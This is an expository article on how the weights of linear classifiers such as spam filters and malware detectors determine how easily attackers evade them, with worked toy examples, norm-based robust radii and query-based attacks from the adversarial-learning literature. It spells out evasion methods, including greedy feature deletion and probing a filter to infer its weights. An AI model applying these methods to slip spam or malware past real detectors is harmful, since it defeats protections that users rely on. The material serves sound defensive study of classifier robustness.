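# How the weights of a linear classifier determine its vulnerability to adversarial inputs

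## Linear classifiers, their weights and the attacker who edits the input

A linear classifier assigns an input, such as an email, to a class based on a list of features, such as whether a given word occurs in it. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called the feature's weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Spam filters and malware detectors often work this way, and attackers try to evade them. A spammer, for example, can rewrite a message until the filter misclassifies it.

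How much an attacker must rewrite to change the classifier's output depends largely on the weights. If most of the total weight is on two or three features, two or three edits may be enough. If the weights are similar in size, an attacker who edits word by word has to make more changes. Similar weights protect much less against an attacker who can change every feature slightly, so how well a given distribution of weights protects the classifier depends on the attacker.

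### The score

For an input with d features, the classifier computes the score

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where x holds the feature values, w the weights, and b is a constant called the bias. In a spam filter a positive score means spam and a negative score means legitimate mail. Take a toy filter that knows five words, with invented weights. Each feature is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not.

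| Word | Weight | In the email? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| lottery | +3.0 | yes | +3.0 |
| free | +0.8 | yes | +0.8 |
| offer | +0.7 | yes | +0.7 |
| click | +0.6 | yes | +0.6 |
| meeting | −1.5 | no | 0 |
| (bias) | | | −2.5 |
| Score | | | +2.6 |

The filter labels the email spam only if its words contribute more than 2.5 in total, so the bias acts as a threshold. Here the words contribute 5.1, and a spammer must remove the surplus of 2.6 to get the message through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this surplus the gap. With more than two classes, a linear classifier computes a score for each class from that class's own weights and bias, then picks the class with the highest score.

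Naive Bayes, for years the standard method for filtering spam, gets its weights by little more than counting. It estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. A word that occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail contributes ln 20, or about 3.0, to the score whenever it is present. Absent words contribute a little too, but those terms can be included in the bias and the weights. Because the contributions are added together, naive Bayes on word features is a linear classifier.

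### Training and use

Other methods search for the weights directly. They start from labelled examples, with y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail, and look for the w and b that minimise the sum of a loss and a penalty. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and the penalty grows with the size of the weights. The penalty makes the classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in the training sample, and its exact form strongly affects how the weight is distributed across the features.

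The support vector machine, or SVM, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). A spam email that scores 2.6 costs nothing, one that scores 0.4 costs 0.6 although the filter labels it correctly, and one that scores −0.4 costs 1.4. The standard SVM minimises

½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)),

where the constant C sets how much the training errors count against the penalty. (SVMs also exist in non-linear forms, which replace the weighted sum by comparisons with training examples.) Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))), so that the toy email above is spam with probability 0.93. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·g(x))), which shrinks as the score moves to the correct side but never reaches zero. Neither loss has a term for what a sender might do to the email afterwards.

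Linear classifiers are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Lowd and Meek attribute their popularity to "efficacy, simplicity and scalability". In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) point to low demands on processing time and memory, which suit phones and embedded devices, and to decisions that people can interpret; their example is SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter that contains a linear classifier. A weighted sum still requires about as little computation as a classifier can. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that predictive AI, meaning systems that assign labels or numbers rather than generate text or images, still accounts for most industrial applications. Its examples include logistic regression and SVMs, but also convolutional neural networks, so this majority covers much more than linear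 classifiers.

The table above shows the filter's owner why the email counted as spam, and it also shows a spammer which word to remove.

### Editing the email

An evasion attack edits an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier assigns it the wrong class. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes what the classifier learns by tampering with the training data, the labels or the model itself. NIST separates the two by the stage at which they occur, deployment for evasion and training for poisoning. Because the weights stay fixed during an evasion attack, it may be possible to infer something from them about how vulnerable the classifier is.

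Suppose the spammer deletes three words with small weights, "free", "offer" and "click", from the toy email. The score drops by 2.1 to 0.5, and the filter still blocks the message. If he deletes only the heavily weighted "lottery", the score drops by 3.0 to −0.4 and the message passes.

A second filter has the same bias but five weights of equal size, +1.275 for each of the first four words and −1.275 for "meeting". It also gives the original email a score of 2.6. Any two edits lower the score by at most 2.55, so the spammer needs three.

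The equal weights can also block legitimate email. A shop's newsletter that contains "free", "offer" and "click" scores −0.4 on the first filter and gets through, but it scores 1.325 on the second and goes to the spam folder. Once the spammer has deleted "lottery", his email and the newsletter have identical features, so any filter that looks at only these five words must pass both or block both.

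Because the score is linear, changing feature j by δ changes the score by wⱼδ, whatever the values of the other features. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) note in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that the gradient of the score g is therefore w at every input. Against a neural network, the attacker has to recompute the gradient at each step, and the path may end in a flat region where the score stops falling before the input has crossed the boundary. A linear score has no such flat regions unless all the weights are zero.

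### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The toy example made many unstated assumptions about the spammer. Biggio and colleagues say that one has to state the attacker's goal, his knowledge of the classifier, and his capability, meaning the changes he can make.

They argue that an attacker should aim to do more than barely cross the boundary. The spam that scores −0.4 would be caught again if the filter's owner lowered the threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 (at the expense of the newsletter). They therefore assume that the attacker seeks the lowest score he can reach within a limit on the size of the edit. Formally, he starts from an input x₀ and looks for the x that minimises g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max, where d measures the size of the edit. A spammer allowed two edits would delete "lottery" and add "meeting", which brings the toy score to −1.9.

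An attacker's knowledge can range from all the weights to only the labels that the classifier returns for messages he submits. With perfect knowledge he can minimise the true score, and designers usually test against this case because it is the worst. An attacker who knows only the features and the type of classifier can collect similar data, train a substitute on it, and use the substitute's weights to design his attack. If he can get the real classifier's labels for that data, the substitute should resemble the real classifier more closely.

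Applications differ most in what the attacker can change. Demontis and colleagues tested classifiers of PDF files that use counts of 114 keywords, each tied to an action that an object in the file performs. An attacker can easily insert more keywords, but removing them may break the malicious file, so the simulated attacks only increased the counts. Such an attacker can't exploit a large positive weight and needs features with negative weights. Spammers can face a similar limit. If an email is selling the lottery, it has to keep the word "lottery". Adding "meeting" alone then leaves the toy score at 1.1, and evading the filter takes at least three edits, the same number as for the filter with equal weights.

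The cost of an edit also decides whether the attacker prefers a few big changes or many small ones. A sparse attack changes few features, each possibly by a lot. It fits text, where a spammer wants to alter as few words as possible and keep the message readable. A dense attack changes many features a little, and it fits images, where a slight change to every pixel may be less conspicuous than a drastic change to a handful. On handwritten digits, the two produce visibly different results: salt-and-pepper specks from the sparse attack and a slight blur from the dense one. (The formal versions differ in the norm, or measure of length, that one applies to the edit.)

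Equal weights limit an attacker who can change only one feature much more than one who can change every feature slightly. Suppose a classifier of digit images takes 784 pixels, with grey levels from 0 to 255, and each pixel's weight has an absolute value of 0.01. An attacker who can alter one pixel can move the score by at most 2.55. An attacker who can shift every pixel by ten grey levels can move it by 78.4, because the small effects add up, provided every pixel has room to move in the direction he wants.

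### Where the question came from

The study of such attacks grew out of spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that nearly all data-mining methods assumed that data did not react to the classifier, and they modelled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. Their spammer knows the naive Bayes filter completely, incurs a penalty for each change to an email, and looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the email past the filter. In the simplest version, he can only add words, up to 20 of them, and his best strategy is a greedy one, adding words in order of how much each lowers the spam score.

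Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on the Ling-Spam corpus, which holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the classifier missed 408.

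Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the attack. It missed only 93 of the spams with added words and blocked no legitimate mail, but this result assumes that the spammer follows the predicted plan and believes he still faces the old filter. When the two sides took repeated turns, their strategies never settled. Words that spammers borrowed from legitimate mail soon stopped looking legitimate, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful again.

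Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, but they found that he doesn't need it. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can submit others to see whether they are blocked. He changes the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. If the features are continuous, he can then vary each of the others in turn and find its weight relative to the first, to any desired precision, with a manageable number of queries. Present-or-absent features are harder, and even finding which ones have non-zero weights can be computationally intractable. But when every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's procedure finds an evading message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Keeping the weights secret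 is therefore a weak defence if the attacker can query the filter freely.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, warned against putting too much weight on any single feature, however informative it looks in training. Besides spammers, they considered features that are lost without an attacker, as when a topical keyword such as "hurricane" goes out of date or a camera pixel fails. In one experiment, they generated labels from 20 features, with a true weight of 5 on the first and −2 on each of the others, then set the first feature to zero in a growing share of the test inputs. The error of a standard SVM rose as the deletions became more frequent, while the error of a classifier they had trained to withstand the worst single deletion stayed roughly constant.

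Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, turned the idea into a general strategy for linear classifiers. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, explain the reasoning in detail. Training gives the largest absolute weights to the features that best separate the classes, and a spammer can often guess which features those are without seeing the filter. If the designer makes the weights more even, the spammer has to change more features. One of Kolcz and Teo's methods averages many classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the features. They expected flatter weights to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary mail, as happened with the newsletter above.

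The argument rested on intuition and some experiments. Demontis and colleagues later objected that the criteria were heuristic, and that nobody had clearly established when evenly spread weights are effective, let alone optimal. They also noted that spreading the weights conflicts with the needs of phones and embedded devices, where designers prefer sparse weights, many of them exactly zero, because these save memory and time and make the decisions easier to interpret.

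## How the attacker's costs decide which weights matter

Classifiers A and B each have ten features and a bias of −5.5. A has the weights 4, 2 and 1, five weights of 0.5 and two of 0.25, while B's weights are all 1. Both sets add up to 10, so an input with the value 1 on every feature scores 4.5 on either classifier. Suppose an attacker wants to lower that score to the boundary at zero. If only the number of features he deletes matters, A is easier to evade, because it takes two deletions and B takes five. If he can change all ten features at once and only the size of the largest change matters, the two are equally hard to evade.

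### The largest drop for a given budget

An edit adds a vector of changes δ to the input, and the score changes by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_d δ_d.

The attacker wants to make this sum as negative as possible while keeping the size of δ within a budget ε. Most papers measure that size with one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any feature. The ℓ1 norm suits sparse attacks, and the other two suit dense ones.

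Under an ℓ1 budget of ε, each unit of change in feature j moves the score by |wⱼ|. The attacker therefore puts all the change into the feature with the largest |wⱼ|, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖∞. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each feature can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. The attacker therefore moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, so the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂.

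All three results are cases of Hölder's inequality,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ counts as 0.

The norm on the weights is called the dual of the norm on the edit. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the largest value of |w·δ| over all edits δ of size at most 1, which is the most that an edit of size 1 can change the score.

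To reach the boundary, the attacker has to move the score by |g(x)|. The smallest edit that does this has the size

r(x) = |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q,

which is the robust radius of the input x. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines such a radius for any classifier, as the size of the smallest edit that changes the label. For neural networks it is usually too expensive to compute exactly, but for a linear classifier it takes one division. With several classes, the attacker has to close the gap between the winning score and a rival's. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, divide each such gap by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and the smallest result is the radius.

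Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove the two-class formula and give the edit that attains it. For p > 1 it is

δⱼ = −g(x) · sign(wⱼ) |wⱼ|^(1/(p−1)) / ‖w‖_q^q.

The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how the attack depends on the norm. At p = ∞ it is 0, so every feature changes by the same amount. At p = 2 it is 1, so the changes are proportional to the weights. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the change concentrates entirely on the feature with the largest weight. The results for A and B are as follows.

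| Norm of the edit | Best attack on A | Radius of A | Radius of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | lower the first feature by 1.125 | 1.125 | 4.5 |
| ℓ2 | lower the first by 0.80, the second by 0.40, the third by 0.20, the rest by 0.10 or 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| ℓ∞ | lower every feature by 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because each row uses a different measure of cost. Against B, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers make the same edit, lowering every feature by 0.45.

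The formula also assumes that features can take any value. The ℓ1 attack on A lowers the first feature from 1 to −0.125, which is impossible if the feature is, say, a frequency. If all values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker lowers the first feature to 0 and removes the remaining 0.5 from the score by lowering the second feature by 0.25. The total cost rises to 1.25. Restrictions like this can raise the cost of evasion but never lower it, so the robust radius is a lower bound on the real cost.

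For a single classifier, changing the norm multiplies every input's radius by the same factor, since only the denominator changes. The inputs most vulnerable under one norm are therefore the most vulnerable under all of them. But the factor differs between classifiers. Going from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ attacks divides A's radii by 2.5 and B's by 10. Risse and colleagues construct a small data set and two linear classifiers. One classifier has lower error under ℓ∞ attacks at every budget, but the other has lower error under ℓ2 attacks at some budgets. So testing two classifiers against one kind of attack can't show which is safer against another kind.

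### Deleting and adding whole features

A feature that records whether a word appears in an email is binary, so the attacker can't change it by a fraction. Flipping a binary feature, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, moves the score by exactly |wⱼ|.

If every flip costs the same, a greedy rule reaches the boundary in the fewest flips. The attacker goes through the features from largest |wⱼ| to smallest, flips each one whose flip lowers the score, and stops at the boundary. This is optimal because K flips can't lower the score by more than the sum of the K largest available drops, which are the ones the greedy rule takes. Against A, the first flip lowers the score from 4.5 to 0.5 and the second lowers it to −1.5. Against B, each flip lowers the score by 1, and the score turns negative at the fifth.

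An attacker can't exploit the weight on a feature they can't change. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, point out that the author of a malicious Android app can safely request extra permissions but can't remove the ones the app needs. An attacker who could only add features would fail against A or B, where every feature is already present.

The greedy argument also limits how much each edit can achieve on average. Demontis and colleagues define the sensitivity of a classifier as the drop in score divided by the size of the edit. Write |w₍₁₎| for the largest absolute weight, |w₍₂₎| for the second largest, and so on. For an edit x′ that flips K features,

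(g(x) − g(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ ‖w‖∞.

The first inequality holds because no K flips can cause a larger drop than flipping the inputs with the K largest weights, and the second because a mean can't exceed the largest value in it. In A, the average drop per flip is at most 4 for one flip, 3 for two and 2.33 for three, and it falls to 1 if the attacker flips all ten. In B, it is 1 for any number of flips.

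Dividing w and b by the same positive number changes no labels, so one can rescale any classifier until ‖w‖₁ = 1. The largest weight then lies between 1/d, when all weights have the same size, and 1, when a single feature has all the weight. It is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, the lowest possible value for ten features. This provides a previously missing justification for Kolcz and Teo's advice to spread the weights, at least when each feature the attacker changes adds to the cost.

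The largest weight gives only a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs, |g(x)|/‖w‖∞, which is 1.125 for A and 4.5 for B. Rounded up to 2 and 5, these are the exact numbers needed. The bound is loose for a classifier with one weight of 4 and sixty of 0.1, which also add up to 10, and an input with all the features and a score of 4.5. It is again two flips, as for A, but deleting the feature with the largest weight leaves a score of 0.5, and the attacker needs five more deletions to reach the boundary. The mean of the two largest weights is 2.05, so two flips can lower the score by at most 4.1, which isn't enough.

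### Many small changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the ℓ∞ attack famous. The paper starts from the limited precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so lose any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not treat two images differently when every pixel differs by less than this, but a linear classifier may. If an image has n pixels and the average absolute weight is m, moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by εmn, which equals ε‖w‖₁. With the change per pixel fixed at ε, the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

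They tested this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits, and 99% after they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. No other edit that changes each pixel by at most 0.25 does more damage to a logistic regression. A change of 0.25 is far larger than the precision of a pixel, but they argued that MNIST pixels record little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits.

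A linear classifier can hold up well under random noise and still fail under attack, because the damage comes from choosing the sign of every change correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues note that random noise with an average of zero leaves the score unchanged on average. In the earlier example of 784 pixels, shifting every pixel in the right direction moved the score by 78.4. If a coin toss picks each direction instead, the typical change (one standard deviation) is only 2.8.

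Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument is based only on the change in the score, not the score itself. If weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the change to the score stays constant. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, more than fifty times as many, and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of the digits. Raising that to 99% took ℓ2 edits of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

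The objection seems to show that high dimension alone doesn't make a linear classifier fragile. But Tanay and Griffin made the extra pixels by interpolating between the old ones, so the new features largely repeated the same evidence and raised the score along with the norm. Extra features that raise only the norm would still help the attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues mainly wanted to explain the weakness of deep neural networks, but their argument has a further problem there. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this and found that the step from an image to its attacked version crossed many separate linear pieces. The assumption holds by definition for a linear classifier.

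### Why the norm alone cannot rank classifiers

A and B are equally vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks because their weights have the same ℓ1 norm. Classifiers with the same ℓ2 norm, which the standard SVM penalises, can differ in their vulnerability to these attacks. For a fixed ‖w‖₂, the ℓ1 norm ranges from ‖w‖₂, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d‖w‖₂, when all d weights have the same absolute value.

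Dividing A's weights by 4.73 and B's by 3.16 gives both an ℓ2 norm of 1. Their ℓ1 norms are then 2.11 and 3.16. If the biases are set so that the input scores 1 on each classifier, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.47 for A and 0.32 for B. No set of ten weights with this ℓ2 norm and score has a smaller ℓ∞ radius than B's. B is still harder to attack by deleting whole features, since it takes four deletions and A takes two.

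Steunou and colleagues accordingly recommend sparse weights rather than flat ones against dense attacks. They study principal component analysis, which condenses an image into a smaller number of weighted sums of its pixels, and compare the ordinary method with a sparse version that sets many of the weights in each sum to zero. In both versions, the weights of each sum have an ℓ2 norm of 1. They argue that the zeros shrink the dual norms and so enlarge the robust radius of a linear classifier that works on the sums. Their proof shows only that the zeros lower an upper limit on the dual norm, and it doesn't account for how they change the score, so it gives a reason to expect larger radii but doesn't guarantee them. In their experiments, which used a small neural network on top of the sums, the sparse version lost accuracy more slowly under attack.

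The score also depends on the weights, so it can overturn such comparisons. If the rescaled A and B both have zero bias, the input scores 2.11 on A and 3.16 on B. These scores equal the ℓ1 norms of the two weight vectors, so the ℓ∞ radius is 1 for both and B is no longer at a disadvantage.

Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 × 100 pixels in which the left half is random noise and the right half is either all black or all white. A linear SVM learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. The 5,000 weights on the right give every image a score far from the boundary, even though they also let a dense attack combine small changes across many pixels. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to turn the entire right half mid-grey, at which point a person couldn't tell the class either.

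Conversely, a weight can add to the norm but rarely affect the score. If B gains an eleventh feature that almost no input has, with a weight of −5, its accuracy and its scores on ordinary inputs stay the same. But the attacker who needed five deletions before can now evade B with one edit, by adding the new feature, which lowers the score to −0.5. Tanay and Griffin describe a general form of this, in which the boundary tilts along a direction where the data barely vary. The edits needed for evasion can then become arbitrarily small without hurting the classifier's performance on normal data.

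Comparing classifiers by their norms requires a common scale, because multiplying w and b by ten multiplies both the scores and the norm by ten but leaves every radius unchanged. One way to fix the scale is to require each training input to score at least 1 on its correct side, which makes every training input's radius at least 1/‖w‖_q. The most robust linear classifier is the one that meets this requirement with the smallest dual norm, according to a theorem that Faghri and colleagues restate from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that have to hold up under worst-case data. Each kind of attack therefore has its own matching penalty on the weights. The theorem applies only if some linear classifier gets every training input right. The classifier it identifies maximises the radius of the training input closest to the boundary, so other inputs may have smaller radii under this classifier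 than under another.

### Edits that cost different amounts

So far a unit of change has cost the same on every feature. Lowd and Meek allow each feature its own price. In their model the attacker starts from the message he would most like to send, xᵃ, and a different message x costs him

a(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ |xⱼ − xⱼᵃ|,

where aⱼ is the price of changing feature j by one unit. For a spammer, removing the name of the product probably costs more than removing most other words.

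Spending one unit of money on feature j now changes the score by |wⱼ|/aⱼ. With continuous features, the best attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and the smallest cost of evasion is |g(x)| divided by that ratio. Suppose that changing A's first feature costs 10 per unit and changing any other costs 1. The first feature's ratio drops to 0.4, while the second has a ratio of 2. The attacker therefore lowers the second feature by 2.25, at a cost of 2.25, and leaves the first unchanged even though it has the largest weight.

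Equal weights are much less attractive when some features cost more to change than others. If one of B's ten features costs only 0.1 per unit to change, its ratio of weight to cost is 10, and evasion costs 0.45 instead of 4.5. For a given total weight, the highest ratio is lowest when each weight is proportional to the cost of changing its feature. The designer should therefore put the most weight on the features that cost the most to change, and equal weights are best only if all the costs are equal.

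With binary features, choosing by ratio can fail because the attacker must delete a feature entirely or not at all. Suppose the first three features of A take 20, 9 and 4 minutes to delete, and the others 10 minutes each. The third feature has the best ratio, then the second, then the first. An attacker who follows this order deletes all three in 33 minutes, although deleting only the first and third would lower the score by 5, which is enough, and take 24 minutes. Finding the set of features that takes the least time to delete is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. A designer who uses the ratio rule may therefore overestimate how long evasion takes.

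### Finding the best feature by queries

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still look for the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost by submitting test messages. If the features are continuous, he can estimate their relative weights with Lowd and Meek's method, which starts from a message whose score is a known distance from the boundary and varies one feature at a time. A feature with twice the weight needs half the change to flip the label. He then divides each estimated weight by the cost of changing that feature and edits the feature with the best ratio.

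Lowd and Meek prove that the cost of this attack is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε > 0 the attacker chooses. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits needed to write the weights and messages.

With binary features, the attacker can't make small adjustments and may fail to detect a feature with a small weight. Suppose the threshold and all the weights but one are whole numbers, and the remaining weight is a small fraction. The feature with that weight affects the label only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly the threshold. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is computationally hard.

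Lowd and Meek's attacker gets around this by never learning the weights. He starts from a legitimate message that the filter accepts and treats it as his spam with many changes. He undoes every change he doesn't need to get past the filter. Then he looks for two changes that he can replace with a single new one without being blocked, and repeats both steps until neither helps. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could pass, the best change in it would lower the score by more than the two weakest changes in his own message combined, and he would have found that replacement. So when all changes cost the same, his final message is guaranteed to cost at most twice the minimum.

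*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended Lowd and Meek's results from linear classifiers to all classifiers in which one of the two classes is a convex region, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. An attacker can also evade these classifiers at close to the minimum cost with polynomially many queries, without reconstructing the boundary.

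Lowd and Meek tested the binary procedure on two spam filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter (another name for logistic regression). They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 binary features, and set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words. He needed a median of 23 changes to evade the naive Bayes filter, with a maximum of 723, and a median of 10 to evade the maximum-entropy filter, with a maximum of 49. More than half of his solutions were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%.

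The attack took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against the maximum-entropy filter. Restricting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more changes per message. The figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a single word that flipped the label, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against the maximum-entropy filter.

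According to Lowd and Meek, the filters differed because the maximum-entropy filter had more large weights, so fewer changes were enough. This explanation fits the greedy rule. But the two training methods also give the same message different scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the scores from that of the larger weights.

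## Measuring how concentrated the weights are

To measure how concentrated a classifier's weights are, one puts the features on comparable scales, sorts the weights by absolute value and adds up the absolute values from the largest down. The running totals show what share of the weight the top feature, the top ten or the top hundred have. Several formulas reduce these totals to a single number, which makes classifiers easy to compare but can hide the weakness an attacker would use.

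### Comparable scales

The size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. Suppose a detector of malicious PDF files gives each occurrence of a keyword a weight of 0.02. If the designer counts occurrences in hundreds instead, the weight becomes 2 and every score stays the same. (Retraining on the new scale could change the decisions, because the penalty in training applies to the weights.) In classifier A, the first feature has a weight of 4, which is 40% of the total. Recording that feature in quarters, so that a value of 1 becomes 4, reduces its weight to 1 and its share to 14%, but makes A no safer.

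The most useful unit of change is one that takes the attacker the same effort on every feature. For binary features that are equally hard to flip, that unit is one flip, and the weights need no adjustment. If the effort differs between features, one divides each weight by the effort needed to change its feature.

Analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation, which can understate how much an attacker can change the score. A word that occurs in 1% of emails has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If its weight is −5, the standardised weight is only about −0.5, but a spammer who adds the word still lowers the score by 5.

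### The sorted curve

Kolcz and Teo described the sorted weights by the function

F(k) = (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍k₎|) / ‖w‖₁,

the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k largest weights. The bias doesn't count, since it belongs to no feature. For A and B the function has these values:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(k) for A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |
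| F(k) for B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |

Equal weights give a straight line, F(k) = k/d. If a single feature has all the weight, F(k) is 1 from the start.

With binary features, k flips can lower the score by at most F(k)‖w‖₁, so reducing a score of 4.5 to zero in A or B requires F(k) to be at least 0.45. A reaches that value at k = 2 and B at k = 5, the same numbers of deletions as before. For other inputs, the attacker may need more flips, because flipping some of the features with the largest weights may raise the score.

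### Three summaries of the curve

Demontis, Russu and colleagues summarise the weights by E, the average absolute weight divided by the largest. Biggio and colleagues (2010) computed the cumulative measure from the whole F(k) curve. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula. A third summary, the effective number of features, equals k when k weights have the same size and the rest are zero.

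| Measure | Formula | Range | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞) | 1/d to 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cumulative measure | 2/(d − 1) · (d − F(1) − … − F(d)) | 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Effective number of features | (‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂)² | 1 to d | 4.5 | 10 |

For A, the ten values of F(k) add up to 7.925, so the cumulative measure is 2/9 times 2.075. The squares of A's weights add up to 22.375, and 100 divided by that is about 4.5.

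The cumulative measure equals 1 − G·d/(d − 1), where G is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) checked common measures against six intuitive requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. The Hoyer measure, which depends on the same ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ as the effective number, failed only the requirement that duplicating every coefficient should leave the result unchanged. These results are a reason to prefer the cumulative measure as a general description of the weights, but the requirements concern sparsity in general and don't take an attacker into account.

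For attacks on continuous features, the product d·E is the ratio of the ℓ1 radius to the ℓ∞ radius, which is 2.5 for A and 10 for B. The square root of the effective number is the ratio of the ℓ2 radius to the ℓ∞ radius. A high value of E or the effective number therefore means that a classifier resists sparser attacks well compared with dense ones, but its radius may still be small under every norm.

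### How the summaries mislead

Because E uses only the largest weight and the total, a single outlier can dominate it. For example, two classifiers might each have 100 features, all present in the input and all with positive weights. The first has one weight of 10 and 99 weights of 1, while the second has ten weights of 10 and 90 weights of 0.1. Both sets of weights add up to 109, so E is 0.11 for both. But if the input scores 29.5 on each, the attacker needs 21 deletions to evade the first and only 3 to evade the second.

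The other two measures distinguish the two classifiers. The effective number is 60 for the first and 12 for the second, and the cumulative measure is 0.92 for the first and 0.17 for the second. But a cumulative measure of 0.92 does not show that the first classifier has an outlier. If the input scored 9.5, a single deletion would evade either classifier.

Unused features lower E too. Adding ten features with zero weight to B changes none of its decisions, and the attacker still needs five deletions. But E falls from 1 to 0.5 and the cumulative measure falls to 0.47, while the effective number stays at 10. It is therefore better to leave out zero weights, or at least to compare classifiers on the same set of features.

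Leaving out features merely because they never occur in the data is riskier. To save computation, Biggio and colleagues dropped about half of SpamAssassin's tests because none of the 75,419 emails in their collection triggered them. Such a test belongs in the calculation if it has a large negative weight and a spammer can trigger it.

No measure of evenness takes the score into account. If B's bias were −9.5 instead of −5.5, the same input would score 0.5 and one deletion would be enough to change the classification, although B's weights would still be perfectly even.

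### Hardness of evasion

The hardness of evasion is the average, over all malicious inputs, of the lowest cost at which an attacker can get the input past the classifier, so it does include the score. With binary features of equal cost, it is the average of the minimum number of flips each input needs, which the greedy rule finds. Biggio, Fumera and Roli used this measure in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009) to study whether combining several classifiers makes a spam filter harder to evade.

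Zhang and colleagues tested whether the cumulative measure of evenness, which requires no simulated attack, could replace the hardness of evasion. They trained 200 linear classifiers for spam filtering on 200 samples each and computed both measures. To their surprise, the two were almost uncorrelated. They suggest that evenness fails because it uses only the weights and ignores the data.

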